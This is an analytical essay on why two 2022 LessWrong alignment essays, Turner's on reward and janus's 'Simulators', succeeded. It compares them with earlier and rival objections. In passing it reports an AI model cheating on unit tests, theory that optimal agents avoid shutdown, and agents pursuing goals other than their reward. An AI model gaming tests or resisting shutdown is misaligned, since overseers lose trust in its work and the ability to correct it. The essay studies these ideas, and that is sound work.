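Turner had a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory and had been writing since 2019 about why AI systems might seek power. His best-known results showed that for most reward functions, under certain conditions, the optimal policy keeps its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. These results describe optimal policies, and Turner argued in the reward essay that training probably won't produce them. The essay therefore made some of his own best-known work less relevant, which probably made him more credible as a critic.

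*Reward is not the optimization target* makes unusual use of its author's credentials. It points out that he had made the mistake it criticizes, to show that experts really do make it. This is decent evidence that the mistake exists, although it comes from one person. It does not support his forecast about trained agents, and it is a reason to trust doctorates a little less, since his did not prevent the mistake.

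Turner was also contradicting people with higher standing. His essay attributes the mistaken view to the standard textbook, among others. Turner later said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had relied on the same mistake in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", and that as far as he knew nobody else had objected. Yudkowsky's post came first and Turner's fifth in the same annual review, so voters evidently rated both highly.

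janus had no such credentials. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, by someone who lived in janus's group house in 2023, says janus had been an amateur optics researcher until the summer of 2020, when an old school friend introduced janus to GPT-3. janus first used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and later got direct access to it. janus then built Loom, a program that shows several possible continuations of a text as branches and lets the user choose which to extend. After hundreds of hours of this, janus knew base models better than most of the researchers who were theorising about them.

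By September 2022, janus, a pseudonym for two people, was working at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. "Simulators" thanks eight others for comments on drafts, including Evan Hubinger, who was already well known in the field. Such acknowledgements show that informed people saw a draft, but not that they agreed with it, and Hubinger preferred the word "predictor". Conjecture's name probably did little to help the essay's reception, because the company was new and simulator theory was among its most popular work with alignment researchers.

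### Scott Alexander's two introductions

Scott Alexander, whose blog has many readers who don't follow alignment research, wrote about janus twice. His first piece, *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, came out within three weeks of "Simulators", and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version on 20 September. The piece mostly described janus's experiments. In one, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback almost always answered 63 when asked for a random number, while an older version gave varied answers.

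Alexander also quoted a story in which characters from Harry Potter seem to work out that a language model is writing them. He called this a "rigged demo", because janus had used Loom to pick a favourite from many branches and Alexander had then quoted the best parts. So janus's reputation for getting remarkable text out of GPT-3 came partly from selection, and readers who skipped that passage would not have known this. The random-number result was better evidence of expertise, since anyone with access to the model could check it.

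Alexander's second piece, in January 2023, explained "Simulators" itself. He had found the basic idea rather dull until he read a remark by the blogger nostalgebraist that ChatGPT was GPT playing the character of a helpful assistant. Alexander had thought that training taught ChatGPT to stop simulating, but he now thought it could only simulate and that training had fixed which character it played. He seems to have been persuaded by an explanation of something that had puzzled him rather than by janus's reputation.

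Many of Alexander's readers had only his word for the idea. They also got a stronger claim than janus had made, because Alexander left out the assumption of inner alignment. He said that GPT was not an agent and that he didn't expect better text prediction to make it one. But he was unsure whether the idea taught alignment researchers anything they couldn't learn by thinking about agents directly.

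If his recommendation caused the essay's success, interest should have surged after one of the two pieces. The karma totals date from December 2023, which is too late to show whether it did. The first piece also came so soon after the essay that its effect would be hard to separate from the attention a new post normally gets.

Researchers at large AI companies took up the idea later still. Murray Shanahan of DeepMind helped bring it to *Nature*. janus was surprised that the journal accepted the paper, because neither the paper nor "Simulators" seemed to make the kind of claim that academics usually consider substantial. Anthropic's persona selection model followed in 2026. Their standing may explain why the idea reached academic readers and lasted, but "Simulators" was already popular on the forum before these researchers took it up.

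### People who deferred

The clearest admission of deference came from Olli Järviniemi, who withdrew a favourable review of Turner's reward essay. The review had ranked the essay among the best posts of the year. Asked why he withdrew it, Järviniemi said he had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the algorithms people use, and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He mentioned no argument that had changed his mind.

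Järviniemi later called the withdrawal an overreaction and "probably a mistake", and restored the review. He still thought it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward, but he considered various kinds of reward-seeking very likely. He gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on unit tests, which Turner does not count as evidence against his essay. Järviniemi thus agreed with Turner on one point and disagreed on another, as one would expect of someone judging the claims separately.

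One case can't show how common this was. People rarely admit to following the crowd, and those who praised the essay because they trusted Turner had less reason to explain themselves than someone who had publicly changed his mind. Turner also said that when prominent people such as Yoshua Bengio claimed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, nobody objected unless he did. Some listeners may have been deferring to the speaker, while others may have agreed or thought an objection wasn't worth raising.

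nostalgebraist described something similar among admirers of "Simulators". In a review of the essay, the blogger reported often telling people that they were forgetting to think of GPT as a simulator. They always seemed to agree, and the comments got plenty of upvotes, but the same mistakes kept appearing, even among people who had read the essay and apparently accepted it. This looks like agreement that people hadn't absorbed, and deference could produce it. So could ordinary forgetfulness, since Turner complained of the same thing about people who accepted his point in general.

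Well-known people, including Habryka and Turner, also criticised "Simulators", so voters who wanted to follow an authority had several to choose from. The essay still finished fifteenth. The organisers did not treat such criticism as disloyal. Habryka gave out the first round of prizes for reviews, and Turner's review of "Simulators" won $50 while janus's own review won $100, according to a comment under RobertM's post on the review phase.

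### Karma and the weight of a vote

In LessWrong's guide to voting, jimrandomh and other contributors explain how a user's karma affects the weight of their votes. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 9 from someone with 10,000, and at most 16.

A post's total is therefore a poor measure of how many people liked it. Ignoring downvotes, the 612 points that "Simulators" had in December 2023 could have come from 306 ordinary votes by users with at least 1,000 karma, or from 68 strong votes by users with 10,000 karma. Users earn karma when others upvote what they write, so those whose writing has already been well received have more influence over the scores of later posts.

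In the annual review, by contrast, every voter gets the same 500 points, whatever their karma. Under the rules in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, rating a post 1 uses 1 point, rating it 4 uses 10, and rating it 9 uses 45, so 500 points cover eleven top ratings. If voters exceed their 500 points, all their votes shrink in proportion. *Vote in the LessWrong Review* says the organisers would give more weight to users with at least 1,000 karma when choosing posts for collections, but the published results don't show whether the ranking itself was weighted.

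The weighting of votes may not matter much. When the organisers compared how all voters and those with at least 1,000 karma ranked posts from 2020, the top ten were almost the same, though first place differed. Voters as a whole chose a calculator for the risk of catching Covid, while those with at least 1,000 karma chose a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Weighting could have moved the 2022 essays up or down a little, but it probably doesn't explain why they did well.

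Experienced users had more influence on the review mainly because they rated more posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the 24 voters with at least 10,000 karma cast an average of 34 votes each, while those with less than 1,000 karma cast about 10.

### Other posts by the same people

Turner's fame alone does not explain the reward essay's success, since his other posts did not do as well. "Understanding and avoiding value drift", which he published less than seven weeks later, has 48 points, about a seventh of what the reward essay had in December 2023. In the annual review, other posts he wrote alone or with Quintin Pope came 13th, 44th, 49th and 146th.

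The comparison is even more telling for janus, whose reputation had grown by the time "Mysteries of mode collapse" appeared in November 2022. That post, which examined how further training narrows the range of a model's answers, using the number 63 as an example, finished 97th. All these posts reached the final ballot, which only about one in 32 posts from 2022 did. An author's reputation may have helped a post reach the ballot, but it can't explain why posts by the same author finished so far apart.

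The response to *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, the plainer restatement of Turner's argument, also suggests that reception did not depend much on the author's expertise. The post earned about as much karma as Turner's essay, although its author claimed no expertise and admitted to having been confused about how reinforcement learning works.

The top of the ranking fits the reputation explanation better, since Yudkowsky wrote three of the top six posts. But someone who founded a forum to discuss the questions he cared about would probably write posts that its users considered important anyway, so we can't tell from this how much his name added.

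### Research on status in science

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) is the best-known account of how reputation affects science. Drawing largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. In one of his examples, a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning he was the author. Merton also saw a benefit in reputation, because scientists can't read everything and a familiar name helps them decide what to read.

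In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) measured how an author's name affects referees' judgements. They sent out a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher, and varied which name, if any, the reviewers saw. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's name. Forum voters could well be more influenced by names, since they spend much less time on a post than a referee spends on a paper.

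Merton's theory also predicts that credit for an idea will drift towards its best-known proponent. There is a small sign of this with "Simulators". A 2024 paper on role-play prompting credited its idea to Shanahan and his co-authors without mentioning janus, though later papers often cite both.

In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed that a movement is more likely to arise when people of high standing are unhappy with their field's main ideas. Its success then depends on resources such as jobs and places to publish, on settings where supporters can meet and recruit, and on presenting the ideas in terms that matter to others in the field. They built this theory from existing case studies, so it doesn't show how much each condition contributes. janus had little formal standing but did have a salary from Conjecture, colleagues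 to read drafts, and a forum without referees. On this theory, these advantages may have mattered as much as reputation.

Eminent people can also keep criticism away without trying. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, their collaborators published less in those subfields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had been in a position to block rivals, so outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice.

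Alignment's most prominent writers had built the field around the idea of an agent, and they were alive and active in 2022. Two essays that challenged their assumptions succeeded anyway. One reason may be that a forum post takes a few weeks to write, whereas entering a new subfield of biology can take years and require a grant. However, there is no way to count the critics who decided not to write.

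### When a reputation is evidence

People who can't check an argument often do well to trust someone who has been right about similar things. janus had shown that better prompts let GPT-3 do tasks it had seemed to fail at. That was a good reason to take janus seriously on how base models respond to prompts, but a weaker one on why models behave as they do. In "Mysteries of mode collapse", janus correctly observed that one OpenAI model gave narrow answers, but wrongly attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. janus then added a correction saying that the model had not been trained that way.

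Turner's expertise has similar limits. His doctorate was a reason to trust his account of what an update does, although he had to correct part of that account too. It was a much weaker reason to trust him on what goals a large language model would develop over months of training.

Hiding authors' names from some LessWrong readers, in an experiment like the one by Huber and colleagues, would show how much names affect votes. It wouldn't show whether readers are wrong to rely on names, because known authors might be more reliable. To test that, someone could take posts by well-known and unknown authors that had equal karma soon after publication, and ask judges who can't see the names to score the posts' claims against later evidence. If readers give reputation too much weight, the well-known authors' posts should hold up worse, because part of their karma came from the name. If readers give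 it the right weight, both groups should hold up equally well.

The annual review can't serve as this test, because its voters see who wrote each post. If Turner's name had inflated only the early votes, one would expect his essay to finish below the restatement that had similar karma. It finished far above, but review voters could also see his name and the restatement's acknowledgement that the argument was his.

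## Why did earlier and rival objections draw less attention?

The two essays can be compared with Turner's and janus's other posts, which made different points, and with similar criticism by other people. Several people had made much the same points before 2022, and others attacked the field's concepts that year with less success. Without such cases, nobody can tell what made the two essays succeed.

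Even if most influential objections introduced new words, those objections alone can't show whether new words helped. Suppose forum users wrote 200 framework-level objections, ten became influential, and eight of those ten introduced new words. If 152 of the 190 forgotten objections also introduced new words, an objection had a 5% chance of success with them (8 of 160) and the same chance without them (2 of 40). If only 19 of the forgotten objections did, the chances were about 30% with new words (8 of 27) and 1% without (2 of 173).

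Successful critiques can still show that a feature isn't necessary. For example, Turner's essay did well although its term "cognition-updater" never caught on, so a critique can succeed without popularizing a new term. Only failed critiques that had a feature can show that it isn't enough.

### Before "Simulators"

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one. In *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), a forum post of a few sentences, Gurkenglas suggested having a later version continue the transcript of a Turing test while a person wrote the judge's lines. A model good enough at predicting intelligent speech would produce it. Gurkenglas thought this could lead to a superintelligence that was not automatically a utility maximizer, an agent that chooses whatever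 best serves a fixed goal.

The comments already contain the argument about incentives that janus later made. One reader worried that a capable model might choose outputs that caused people to run it again under easier conditions, and the reply was that training discourages this.

In 2019, the idea depended on impressive abilities that readers had good reason to doubt, and most of the discussion was about whether GPT-2 had them. A sceptic doubted that it could sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2, and later predicted that it would get the median of five small numbers wrong at least a fifth of the time. Another reader had tried the small public version and found its lists somewhat more sorted than not. Someone later linked to GPT-3's arithmetic results.

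After GPT-3 came out, a forum user asked *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*. The user had seen alignment researchers discuss goals, utility functions, deception, tools and oracles, and saw none of these in GPT-3. janus later started from the same mismatch, but the user admitted to not following the field closely and proposed no other categories. One of the few answers defended existing work by arguing that GPT-3 was far too stupid to show such behaviour and that the field exists to prepare for smarter systems. janus found the question only shortly before publishing "Simulators", so it had apparently not spread widely.

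David Chalmers, a well-known philosopher of mind, came closer to janus's distinction between the model and its characters. In July 2020, Zimmermann collected short pieces by nine philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent and was more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them. He added that perhaps people should ask whether those agents are conscious, rather than whether GPT-3 is.

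In the same collection, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave a version that anyone with access to GPT-3 could check. If a prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3's output gives the name Sarah and praises science, but if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, the output gives the name Bob and disparages it.

Chalmers had far more academic standing than janus, and his description fitted the model well. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quotes it, so it did get some attention outside the forum. But it was one paragraph in a piece that also covered intelligence, consciousness and understanding, and Chalmers didn't say what it meant for alignment. His standing and the accuracy of his description were evidently not enough without an argument that alignment researchers could use.

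In *Pitfalls of the agent model* (2021), Alex Flint did write at length for alignment researchers. Flint argued that people who divide the world into an agent and its environment tend to assume that the agent's way of deciding never changes. Developers who assume this about AI may overlook other designs and build a system that does have a fixed way of deciding. They then believe they must either solve a wide range of philosophical and technical problems before switching it on, or hand control to something they can't trust.

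The post scored 11 and drew four comments on the Alignment Forum, where fewer people vote than on LessWrong. It listed twelve pitfalls, including self-hatred and procrastination in people, and its machine examples were robot vacuum cleaners and game-playing programs. "Simulators" quoted the post's warning about AI and applied it to GPT, which interested most readers more than those machines did.

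This report takes all four of these precursors from quotations in "Simulators". It therefore omits any earlier versions that janus never saw, which may have been better or worse than these.

### Before the reward essay

The precursors of Turner's essay were less obscure. Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) informally introduces the paper on "mesa-optimizers" that Olli Järviniemi had found hard to absorb. It distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. A bottle cap is the product of much optimisation but pursues nothing. *Utility ≠ Reward* also makes the comparison with evolution that Turner later used.

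Mikulik also described a test in which an agent learns to reach the exits of mazes where the exit doors are always red. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects scattered about. It may still find the exits, break down and walk into walls, or skilfully collect the red objects. In the last case, it has kept its abilities but was pursuing something other than what earned the reward. The CoinRun experiment later produced a result of this kind when an agent ran to the right although the coin had moved.

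The introduction to the full paper came second in LessWrong's *2019 Review* among voters with at least 1,000 karma. Mikulik's plainer version did not make the top fifteen, although one reader preferred its explanation to the paper's. The plainer restatement of Turner's essay also did worse than the original.

Turner's essay acknowledged *Utility ≠ Reward* in a footnote and claimed to go further. Mikulik had said that a trained agent need not pursue its reward, but still called reward an objective. Turner denied that reward was an objective at all and predicted that agents would not primarily seek it. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, told Turner that it already contained the basic point. He thought people often fail to understand an idea from someone else's explanation, work it out themselves, and then believe their own explanation is the first to contain it.

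Turner replied that he had not found anyone else spelling out how reward changes a network. He later reread Mikulik's post and was pleasantly surprised. When a reader quoted a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, Turner accepted that it had made his points well before he did. Drexler was as blunt as Turner, using the heading "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents", but this was section 18 of a long report about something else.

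The lack of attention to Steve Byrnes's version is the hardest to explain. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) describes a learning system as an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. If the agent expects 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about less desirable. If the prediction is right, the demon does nothing.

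The picture explains why an agent may never come to want reward itself. A child learns that eating candy predicts a particular reward, and comes to want candy. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then the reward is no longer surprising, so the brain signals don't become desirable. Byrnes expected many agents to have a weak drive for reward, which they would trade off against other desires.

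This is close to Turner's forecast, and it also covers systems that plan, which Turner later said his essay did not address. Yet in a list of posts that link to *Utility ≠ Reward*, Byrnes's post has 24 points and Turner's has 389. The two came out about a year apart, and the number of posts on LessWrong rose by less than a fifth from 2021 to 2022, so the forum's growth can explain little of the sixteenfold difference.

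Byrnes was a respected writer on the forum, and he offered a vivid picture, a mechanism and a forecast. But he wrote mainly about brains and one type of algorithm, and mentioned only in passing that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if agents plan to maximize reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* quoted this remark and disagreed, saying that many experts really held this mistaken belief. Turner also put the denial in his title. Murray Davis's account of what makes theories interesting would predict more attention for Turner's version, but the two posts differ in too many ways to confirm that explanation.

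### Other objections in the 2022 vote

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* includes several other posts that attacked common concepts. The highest-ranked was Turner's "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems". Turner rejected many researchers' division of alignment into finding a safe objective and getting the AI to adopt it. Mikulik had suggested in 2019 that this division might be unnecessary. Turner's post came 13th, two places above "Simulators", so rival objections did not always do worse with voters.

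"The shard theory of human values", by Quintin Pope and Turner, proposed that people's values consist of many "shards", which form through learning and each influence decisions in certain situations. The term caught on. Others summarized the theory in nine theses and wrote a rebuttal that reached the final ballot and came 117th. The new term and a well-known author brought the theory plenty of discussion, but the paper came a middling 49th.

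In "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", nostalgebraist questioned the idea of a mind wrapped around one unchanging goal. This post too had a memorable term for its target, "wrapper mind". Within months, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) used the term, while noting that "wrapper mind" largely restated the older idea of a utility maximizer. The post came 76th. Readers did not lack interest in the author, since nostalgebraist's "chinchilla's wild implications", on how much data language models need, came 24th.

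Drexler's "QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research" ranked 151st. He argued that future systems might store knowledge in networks of language-like representations, which people could inspect more easily than the inside of a neural network. Drexler was well regarded and offered a new term, but the leading models of 2022 did not work this way, so readers had no system to try his idea on.

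Most posts from 2022 never reached the final ballot, so even 151st place was a kind of success. The least successful posts do not appear in the results.

None of the four explanations seems to cover why "Thoughts on Human Models", a framework-level objection, did poorly in the 2019 vote. The post criticised researchers because nearly all their plans relied on AI systems that understand people very well. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote it, had promoted the idea at conferences for years. He thought it had failed mainly because he had no answer when people asked what to do instead. A critic agreed that an alternative would have helped, but also found most of the post's arguments weak. Garrabrant then said that the post had probably not conveyed his real reason, which was that safe and dangerous reasoning about people are very hard to tell apart.

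### An argument that readers set aside

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist from outside the field, argued that no method could keep artificial general intelligence safe. His supporters set out the central idea in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Alignment researchers usually worry about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources. Landry's "substrate-needs convergence" does not depend on a system's goals. Over time, the parts that bring about the conditions they need are the ones that last and multiply. Machines need different conditions from living things (making chips, for instance, takes extremely high temperatures), so the environment gradually becomes unsurvivable for people.

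Landry's main supporter on the forums blamed the poor reception on unfamiliar definitions and on readers who judged the work by its style. He also argued that insiders were bound to find the result strange because they had missed it for twenty years. At first he had thought parts of the work read like "word salad", and he came to think it sound only after months of study. He wrote seven summaries, but each still needed long explanations in person. One post introducing the work had a score of 3 and no comments.

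Critics thought the work looked strange because it was bad. One put the chance that it was crankery above 90%, but admitted they didn't understand it. Another pointed out that fully understanding Landry's argument might require reading his 517-page book on metaphysics. These are reasons for a busy person to stop reading, but they don't show that the argument fails.

Readers had more to say once someone restated the argument simply: machines will end up doing whatever helps them spread, whatever their original values. One reader asked why, in that case, Hinduism had never evolved to permit eating cows. Another replied that the ban is economically useful because it lets a family with little land keep a cow that grazes on other people's land. The example may not work, but it is an attempt at a counterexample to the inference, which most of the earlier discussion had not offered. Seven summaries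 should have persuaded more people if wording had been the only obstacle, unless they all left out an important step.

### What the comparison suggests

The table rates each case on the four features. The ratings are rough, and they may be biased because anyone who makes them already knows which essays succeeded.

| Objection | New vocabulary | Checkable predictions | Fit with models of the day | Author's standing | Reception |
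|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Simulators" | Yes | A few | Good | Some | 15th in 2022 |
| *Reward is not the optimization target* | Yes, but it didn't last | Yes | Hard to judge | High | 5th in 2022 |
| *Implications of GPT-2* | No | A few | Weak | Modest | Readers doubted GPT-2's abilities |
| *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT* | No | No | Good | Low | Few answers |
| Chalmers's remark | Two metaphors | No | Good | High among philosophers | Quoted outside the forum |
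| Flint | A little | No | Weak | Some | Score of 11 |
| *Utility ≠ Reward* | Yes | One test | Hard to judge | Some | Outside the top 15 in 2019 |
| *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* | Yes | A few | Partial | Some | 24 points |
| "Inner and outer alignment" | No | Few | Partial | High | 13th in 2022 |
| "The shard theory of human values" | Yes | A few | Indirect | High | 49th in 2022 |
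| "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?" | Yes | Few | Partial | High | 76th in 2022 |
| "QNR prospects" | Yes | Few | Weak | High | 151st in 2022 |
| Landry's argument | A great deal | Only long-term | Weak | Low | Mostly set aside |

New vocabulary was clearly not enough to draw attention, since most of the less successful objections had it. Standing in the field was not enough either, since Drexler and Chalmers both had it and their objections still drew less attention. Few of the objections made predictions that anyone could soon check, so we can't learn much from the table about whether predictions help. A good fit with existing models seems more useful, but the forum question and Chalmers's remark also had that and changed little.

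Those two were also very short. "Simulators" developed a similar thought at length, answered objections to it and gave readers a replacement for the old categories. Turner likewise told readers what to ask instead of "what reward function is safe to maximize?" Landry's conclusion, by contrast, left even his supporter wondering whether there was anything to do. Offering an alternative may therefore matter as much as any of the four features, as Lakatos and Laudan would expect. It doesn't guarantee success either, since shard theory offered one and came 49th.

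Thirteen cases cannot settle this. Four present-or-absent features can combine in sixteen ways, so even an accurate table would leave some combinations empty. The cases also aren't independent, since Turner wrote or co-wrote three of them and the later essays drew on the earlier ones. Reception scores are hard to compare across years because turnout varied. Only 88 people voted in the 2019 review, about a quarter as many as in the 2022 review.

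Comparing "Simulators" with *Implications of GPT-2* cannot separate the effect of timing from that of almost every other factor. Between 2019 and 2022, language models became good enough for readers to see the behaviour that Gurkenglas had to ask them to imagine. In the same years, janus gained experience with GPT-3 and a reputation for it, and other people published remarks that janus could build on. If "Simulators" had appeared word for word in 2019, its description would have matched the available models less well and its author would have been unknown.

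Timing is less of a problem in comparing Turner and Byrnes, who wrote only a year apart, but it may still have mattered. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" appeared about seven weeks before Turner's essay and set off a long argument about whether alignment was likely to fail. Turner thought "AGI Ruin" relied on the mistake about reward, so he was correcting something that many of his readers had just been arguing over.
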